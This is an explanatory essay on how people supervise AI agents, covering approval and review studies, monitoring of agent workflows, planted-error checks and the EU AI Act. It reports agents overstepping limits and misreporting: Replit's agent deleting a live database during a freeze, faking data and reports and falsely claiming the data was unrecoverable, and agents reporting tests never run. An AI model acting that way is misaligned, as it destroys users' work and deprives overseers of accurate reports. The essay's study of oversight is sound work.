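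People change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking every step and stepping in when something goes wrong.

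That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while someone who lets the agent run can stop it only by interrupting. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

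People seem to make most corrections after the AI has acted. In the sessions recorded for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Correcting the agent afterwards works well when it has written code that can be reverted, but badly when it has done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

Reviewers of finished code also become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the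 same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, reviewers would also have approved more of it and commented less. The agents' longer record of good work may have led reviewers to trust them more, but without a measure of quality, we can't tell whether that trust was justified.

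In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about agents' failures were no stricter about approving agents' actions. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

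Some developers may restrict what an agent can reach and then reasonably approve its requests at a glance, so the survey does not show that knowledge makes people careless. The survey also measured general awareness, which is at best the "told" grade of knowledge, rather than knowledge of a flaw the person had encountered. Still, the results suggest that more publicity about incidents would not, by itself, make people read approval requests.

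### What an approval request leaves out

Even a careful supervisor can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what makes the action harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Several steps later, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable.

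*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty people used each version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
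|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, people shown the last version would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. They would still have to compare this with the instructions to judge whether it was allowed.

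Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues could not be sure. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a connection running through several steps, people using either version approved 7 of 30.

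All four rates of unsafe approval are probably lower than they would be at work. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless requests that morning is more like Wolfe's searchers when targets were rare.

### When the work looks finished

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment on reviewing finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it contained an error that the check did not detect (a silent failure). Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions and that incorrect code could pass it.

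Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with a usable result (39%). Among those who failed to fix an error and gave a confidence rating, 79% rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nearly every participant did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose this. To find the error, a participant had to read the relevant line, or try a charge followed by an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero.

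After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then did three more.

| Silent errors for which participants | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 |
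| Fixed it, including by other routes | 10 | 18 |

The amount of checking barely changed, but participants became better at recognising and fixing errors. One said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement resembles the gain from experiencing a failure in Bahner's and Manzey's plants, although practice probably explains some of it. Participants had learned that the agent's code could pass the check and still be wrong, but the errors differed between rounds, so they had to work out each time where the error might be.

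A visible failure may have made people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure.

Another reason for caution is that participants' success rate fell to 9%, well below the 39% of silent errors they fixed before a visible failure. If their extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Either one correct answer made people less careful than they had been at the start, or much of the drop came from chance and differences between the tasks, whose success rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

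### What Replit's user had already seen

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes.

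Lemkin had already seen the agent do similar things before he discovered the deletion on 18 July. By 14 July, according to a timeline by Evoke Security (2025), it had overwritten the app's database without asking, and he was worried about it overwriting his code "again and again". The next day he began isolating each day's changes to protect his progress. TechTarget reports that on 17 July he posted that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day" and kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about it at the end of that day because he liked its writing and its responses to his ideas.

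This is one of the clearest documented cases of an AI agent repeating a known failure, although deleting a database is not quite the same as overwriting one. Lemkin had seen unauthorised changes and taken steps against them. He had not forgotten the flaw, and nothing in the accounts suggests that he ignored a request to delete the data. Telling an agent to stop is poor protection when it is known not to follow instructions, and the freeze evidently left this one able to change the database, so Lemkin had no chance to intervene.

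The agent then reported that the data could not be recovered, which SaaStr later described as false. This was closer to an exact recurrence, since Lemkin had accused the agent of lying only a day earlier. He still "certainly seemed to believe" the report, according to The Stack. Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version of an app, including its database.

He may have had private doubts, and losing a database is stressful. But he also depended on the agent for information about a system it had largely built. To check its report, he needed another source. The documentation was one, but he had to think of consulting it.

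### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these difficulties will grow the longer people work with agents, a problem they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users take shortcuts because they must pursue their own goals while also approving actions, following the agent's plan and reading text that the agent produces faster than they can review it. They also argue that people who hand over their work gradually lose the critical thinking skills and habits they need to check it. Because developers train models partly on human feedback, later models may learn to produce more bad work if tired or unskilled supervisors approve it.

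There is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Some of Dissanayake's participants still assumed that code was correct if it passed, even after learning that the tests were an incomplete check.

The claim that supervising AI agents erodes people's skill is partly inferred from research on older kinds of automation and studies of other uses of AI, such as one that found lower brain connectivity among people who wrote essays with a language model. To test the claim directly, researchers would need to measure the same people's ability to find agents' errors before and after months of supervision. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed left fewer comments over time, but they may have been just as able to find errors.

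Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so losing programming skill would probably make someone a worse supervisor. But participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than those with less. The study had only 36 participants, too few to reliably detect a modest decline in performance with experience.

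The most speculative idea is that poor supervision will make later models worse, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop. Whether this happens depends on which approvals developers use for training and how they filter them.

### Ten thousand requests a day

A driver supervises one car, but a company may have people reviewing requests from hundreds of agents. Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 approval requests a day, and one in 500 contains the same known failure. If they catch 70% of these failures, the number they let through is

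10,000 × 1/500 × (1 − 0.70) = 6

per day, or about 2,190 a year. Catching 70% would be a respectable performance. Wolfe's searchers managed about that when one image in a hundred contained a target, and these failures are five times rarer. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, reviewers would let through about 17 of the 20 failures each day.

At 33 seconds per decision, the median for Hossain's consequence statements, reviewing 10,000 requests takes about 92 hours. Twelve full-time reviewers could do this in a day, each handling more than 800 requests and encountering fewer than two failures.

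Putting an automated check in front of the reviewers reduces the number of failures, but it may leave the ones that are difficult to catch. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands (116 of 1,053). The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5%). People and software seem to have missed some of the same commands, so multiplying their separate miss rates would underestimate how many dangerous commands get past both.

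Reviewers who know what triggers the failure can do much better by concentrating on the requests likely to trigger it. Suppose all 20 failures in 10,000 requests occur among the 400 requests to delete data. One in 20 of those requests then leads to a failure, and reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 400 in about 67 hours, which is less time than they would need to glance at all 10,000.

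### How an agent differs from a car

An agent that has asked for approval waits while its overseer decides, unlike a car, which keeps moving while its driver decides. But in the earlier five-step example, unlimited time would raise overall success only from 62% to 66%, because most failures happened at steps that extra time would not help.

People also have to use the time available to them. Dissanayake's participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they did not, though they could have taken longer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

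Many of an agent's mistakes are also easier to undo than a collision. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for software developers appear to be irreversible. But a pause for approval helps only if the agent asks before taking an irreversible action, and Replit's agent did not ask.

An AI system's failure is often harder to recognise than a car's. A driver can see the lane markings and feel the wheel turn, but a false report of a successful test looks just like a true one, and an invented court case has a plausible name and a page number. Supervisors often rely mainly on the agent's own summary, so those who know that it misreports its work need to check that work independently, for example by running the test or looking up the case.

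An agent's flaws may also change whenever its maker updates the model. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of developer objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code also became a smaller share of the problems, while broken rules and false reports became a larger one. A developer who learned in early 2025 to look mainly for bad code would now check for the wrong thing more often.

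Supervisors can test whether an agent still has a known flaw without putting anyone in danger, whereas a driver can only find out whether the car still swerves towards the barrier by driving past it. After an update, a developer can give the agent a copy of the project with a test that cannot run, and see whether it reports that the test passed. Repeating this 20 times would take an afternoon.

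## Whether a person should be the safeguard against a known failure

A developer who can reproduce an agent's false test reports in an afternoon can usually also write a program that reruns the tests and compares the results. It then seems odd to ask a reviewer to keep watching for the same false report. The case against relying on the reviewer has four premises:

1. Someone can specify the flaw.
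2. People who know about it still miss some recurrences.
3. Training and reminders do not make those misses rare enough.
4. A design change or an automatic check would catch more.

So nobody should leave a known flaw to human vigilance alone.

The word "alone" makes this a modest conclusion, because people can stay involved as long as something else also guards against the flaw. Even so, the argument needs a further assumption about cost. An automatic check is worth having when

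N × (m_p − m_c) × L > C

where N is the number of recurrences a year, m_p is the share that people miss, m_c is the share that still gets through with the check in place, L is the loss from each one that gets through, and C is the yearly cost of the check, including any harmless actions it blocks.

Suppose an agent misreports its tests 2,000 times a year. Reviewers miss 30% of these false reports, and a program that reruns the tests misses 2%, so the program catches 560 more a year than the reviewers. If each missed report costs $100, the program saves $56,000 a year and easily pays for itself. If the agent misreported its tests only twice a year, the program would save $56, and reviewers would miss fewer than one false report a year on average, which is already rare enough.

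### Flaws that are hard to pin down

How well people can learn where an AI system errs depends on how regular its errors are. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, paid online workers to sort objects on a simulated assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted Marvin's answer and it was right, and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button to get the correct answer, but earned nothing for doing so. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

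When Marvin failed on every object of one kind and on no others, workers gradually learned when to override it. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust its answers about small red circles but then accepted its wrong answers about small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the worker had worked out that colour did not matter and made far fewer mistakes. Workers earned less when the errors followed two patterns instead of one.

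Workers struggled most when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50%. The payments may explain some of this, since accepting an answer outside the pattern then earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). But Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results may overstate how well people in general learn.

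Language models are more like the untidy version of Marvin. They make up answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in wording, and Reid and colleagues note that these weaknesses are still hard to characterise scientifically. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for school maths skills where a model got at least one problem in three wrong. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 38% of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11%. Both models are now old, and grouping the problems differently might have revealed more patterns. Still, most of GPT-4o's errors fell outside any group that a user could usefully learn to avoid.

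This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to warn users when a model will fail. It matters less for an automatic check, because a flaw without a known trigger can still have a recognisable result. Nobody can predict which request will lead a model to invent a court case, but a program can look up every case the model cites. The argument therefore covers flaws with a known trigger or a testable result, but not a flaw such as a tendency to write subtly misleading summaries, where finding the error takes much the same judgement as writing a good summary.

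### Staff who overrode faulty scores

People sometimes catch a system's errors even without a warning. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It also marked some high-risk reports for mandatory investigation, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval.

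A technical fault sometimes made the software calculate scores from wrong data, such as a zero for a family that had a history. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Staff investigated 66% of all reports the software marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Families whose scores were too low were also much more likely to receive services after an investigation, which suggests that staff had good reason to investigate them.

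These results count against the idea that people blindly follow a computer. They are weaker evidence that people can guard against a known flaw, because the staff did not know about the fault and may have reached the right decisions without noticing that a score was wrong. They had listened to the call, could look up the family's correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this access and experience helped.

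The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some of the differences arose because information about a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, changed over time. Staff may occasionally have seemed to correct an error when the record had changed later.

A randomised trial has since given stronger evidence that people and software can work well together in this job. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a similar risk score for a random selection of reported families, with a total sample of 4,681. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring families. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in the family.

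Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, though they could not test this directly because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide. The finding is still a good reason to keep people involved where they know things that the software does not. But those social workers were judging every family, which is different from waiting for a rare fault. A reviewer who has only the agent's own summary also lacks the independent information that helped the staff in Allegheny County.

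The premise that people miss some recurrences still holds, because it doesn't require that they miss most of them. Even in Bansal's game, workers with immediate feedback and money at stake eventually learned a simple pattern almost perfectly. A supervisor whose system fails in one obvious way every few minutes may need very little help.

### Whether telling people more is enough

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when they are told precisely where it often fails. The 225 online participants detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a message whenever an item belonged to a group that the AI often got wrong. Each task had two such groups, and the AI was right 40% of the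 time in one and 20% in the other.

People with both the AI and the messages were more accurate than people without AI in two of the three tasks. But the messages significantly improved accuracy on only one of the six groups they described, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without a message did worse on these birds than people with no AI, so the message seems to have undone harm caused by the AI's advice.

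The hotel reviews are a more striking case. The message told participants that the AI was right only 20% of the time on reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either truthful or deceptive, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer on these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Participants who saw the message did not do significantly better on them. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. With about 25 people in each condition and five reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but not widespread reversal of the AI's answers.

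Later attempts to teach people about AI errors have had mixed results. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to find where people should and should not rely on an AI, then taught them those rules. According to Stringham and colleagues, the training improved people's accuracy on an image task but not on exam questions they answered with a language model's help.

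Stringham and colleagues suspected that some people had learned when the model would fail but could not answer the questions themselves. They repeated the lesson with 20 people and asked only whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen became better at predicting its failures overall, but their accuracy fell in four subjects, including from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the lesson's rules to questions that did not fit them. Practice could account for some of the overall improvement, because participants saw the same questions before and after the lesson and the study had no untaught group.

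Explaining how a system works could even make people less careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with spelling or grammatical errors. Those who had learned how the assistant worked produced letters with more errors than those who had learned only how to use it. Rismani and colleagues think understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. Their pilot study of eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result needs to be replicated. Neither group learned about the specific errors, so the study tests general education about AI rather than a warning about a known flaw.

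Better teaching clearly helps in some cases, and if-then plans might help more. But around a quarter of the drivers who had taken a class on their car's limits still hit the obstacle, and nothing in the research on AI users suggests that a lesson or message would reliably bring a failure rate like that close to zero. Whether the remaining misses are too many depends on N and L in the formula. Missing some spelling errors in a cover letter may be acceptable, but missing commands that can delete a company's records probably isn't.

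### Fixing the flaw or blocking the action

A successful fix is the best option because nobody then has to remember the flaw. Regulators required one for the 737 MAX, in the form of new flight control software. But developers often cannot fix a language model by finding and correcting one faulty line. Cabrera and colleagues describe interviews with developers whose attempts to fix one problem caused the model to fail in unrelated ways. Other developers avoided updates for fear of adding new failures.

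A fix can also make users' knowledge out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate version of an AI led to worse decisions, because it made errors on cases where users had learned to trust it. Developers therefore need to test for new faults as well as the old one, and tell users what has changed.

When nobody can remove a flaw, the maker can sometimes block the action that makes it dangerous. A carmaker could program a car to hand control back to the driver well before a junction it handles badly. A company could deny its agent permission to alter the live database, so that a mistaken command would fail. These restrictions don't depend on anyone noticing the fault as it happens, but they remove a function that may work most of the time.

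Hossain and colleagues tested a more selective block on agents that combine harmless-looking steps into something the user has forbidden. Their monitor records the commands the agent issues and does not use the agent's account of its work. When the agent creates a file, the monitor lists every source that went into it. If the agent then tries to send the file, the monitor compares that list with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown.

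The monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. In a test with one agent, blocking both forbidden and unknown actions cut the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43% to 5% while stopping only a few harmless tasks. Volunteers in the same researchers' approval experiment let through a much larger share of unsafe requests, even with the best screen. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much better the monitor is. But the result fits Anthropic's larger experiment, in which an automated check did far better than people.

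Automatic checks have their own faults, and a design change can be more dangerous than the problem it addresses, as MCAS was. A check on an agent is usually less dangerous, because wrongly blocking an action tends to cause a delay rather than a crash. But a check that wrongly blocked a hospital's urgent drug order could do serious harm.

The premise that a design change would catch more therefore needs testing for each flaw. It is most plausible where the rule is explicit and the software has access to all the relevant facts, as with a file that must not leave the company, and least plausible where the right decision depends on information only a person has, as on the child-welfare hotline.

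### Making human checks work better

Some flaws will remain that nobody can fix or block. For these, the next best option may be a warning at the moment of risk, so people don't have to remember the flaw. In the simulated air traffic control experiment, flashing reminders that also showed people what to do worked well. Cabrera's messages also appeared at the right moment, but they gave only the AI's accuracy and mostly failed to correct the errors they described.

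A warning can also make the rest of the work look safer than it is. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that highlighting likely errors in a translation encouraged people to rely on it too much, whereas showing a transcription of the original speech helped them understand how the system erred. Readers may have assumed the unhighlighted parts were correct. A good warning for a known flaw would name the next action, such as "look up this case before filing", without implying that everything else is fine.

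Another option is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, where the answer pulls people's judgement towards it. It also leaves a record of how often the AI changed somebody's mind. However, it may not prevent mistakes. The general practitioners in the skin-lesion study had made their own diagnosis first, and wrong advice still made them much less accurate.

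Judging first also makes people do much of the work they wanted the AI to do. That is reasonable for a radiologist who was going to read the scan anyway, but not for someone whose agent has just changed 40 files. It would be more practical to ask that person for one prediction relevant to the known flaw, such as how many tests should have run, and then show them the actual number.

Employers can also check whether their reviewers are still catching the flaw. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They report no trial of this method, so its effect on safety is unknown. But it suits known flaws particularly well, because the employer can plant a harmless copy of the failure the reviewer is supposed to catch.

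Planted errors would quickly expose poor supervision. In the earlier example, each reviewer handled about 800 requests a day and encountered fewer than two real failures. Reviewing 16 planted errors would add about nine minutes a day, and a reviewer who missed 30% of them would miss about five on the first day.

Proving that somebody is very good takes much longer. If a reviewer misses a share m of errors, the chance of catching n planted ones in a row is

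(1 − m)^n

For a reviewer who misses 1%, this chance falls to 5% only when n is about 300. To be reasonably confident that the reviewer missed no more than 1%, an employer would therefore need about four working weeks without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to errors like the planted ones.

The extra errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But these errors would still make up only about 2% of requests, so the improvement could be small. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. Reviewers who expect a penalty for every miss may learn to reject anything unusual, which would raise their score but make them less useful.

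### Who answers for the decision

Some people defend human oversight because it provides someone to hold responsible. If software alone decides which reports of child abuse to investigate, a family may have nobody to explain or reverse a bad decision. People can also pursue aims the software was not built for. Grimon and Mills estimate that social workers protected Hispanic and low-income families from the disproportionate number of investigations the algorithm alone would have produced.

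These are good reasons to keep a person in charge of the decision, but that person need not be the only defence against a known fault. A company can have software block the fault and still appoint someone to answer for the block, hear complaints about it and overrule it. Leaving the fault to a reviewer can make accountability worse. If a maker knows that its agent reports tests it never ran, and a reviewer with half a minute per request misses a false report, blaming the reviewer hides the maker's decision to leave the fault in place.

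European law requires both human oversight and safer design. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

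These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July. The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Article 14 in Section 2, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

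Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of these requirements on its own. Lessons about overtrust did not improve drivers' decisions, and physicians trained in the weaknesses of language models still followed flawed advice. The power to stop or reverse an action is more useful, if the overseer has enough time and independent information to use it.

A provider could not meet the Act's requirements just by warning about bias. Article 9, which will start to apply on the same dates, requires providers to eliminate or reduce known risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use controls for the risks that remain. A provider who knows that a high-risk system invents references would therefore have to try to remove or block that fault, as well as tell the people who supervise the system about it.
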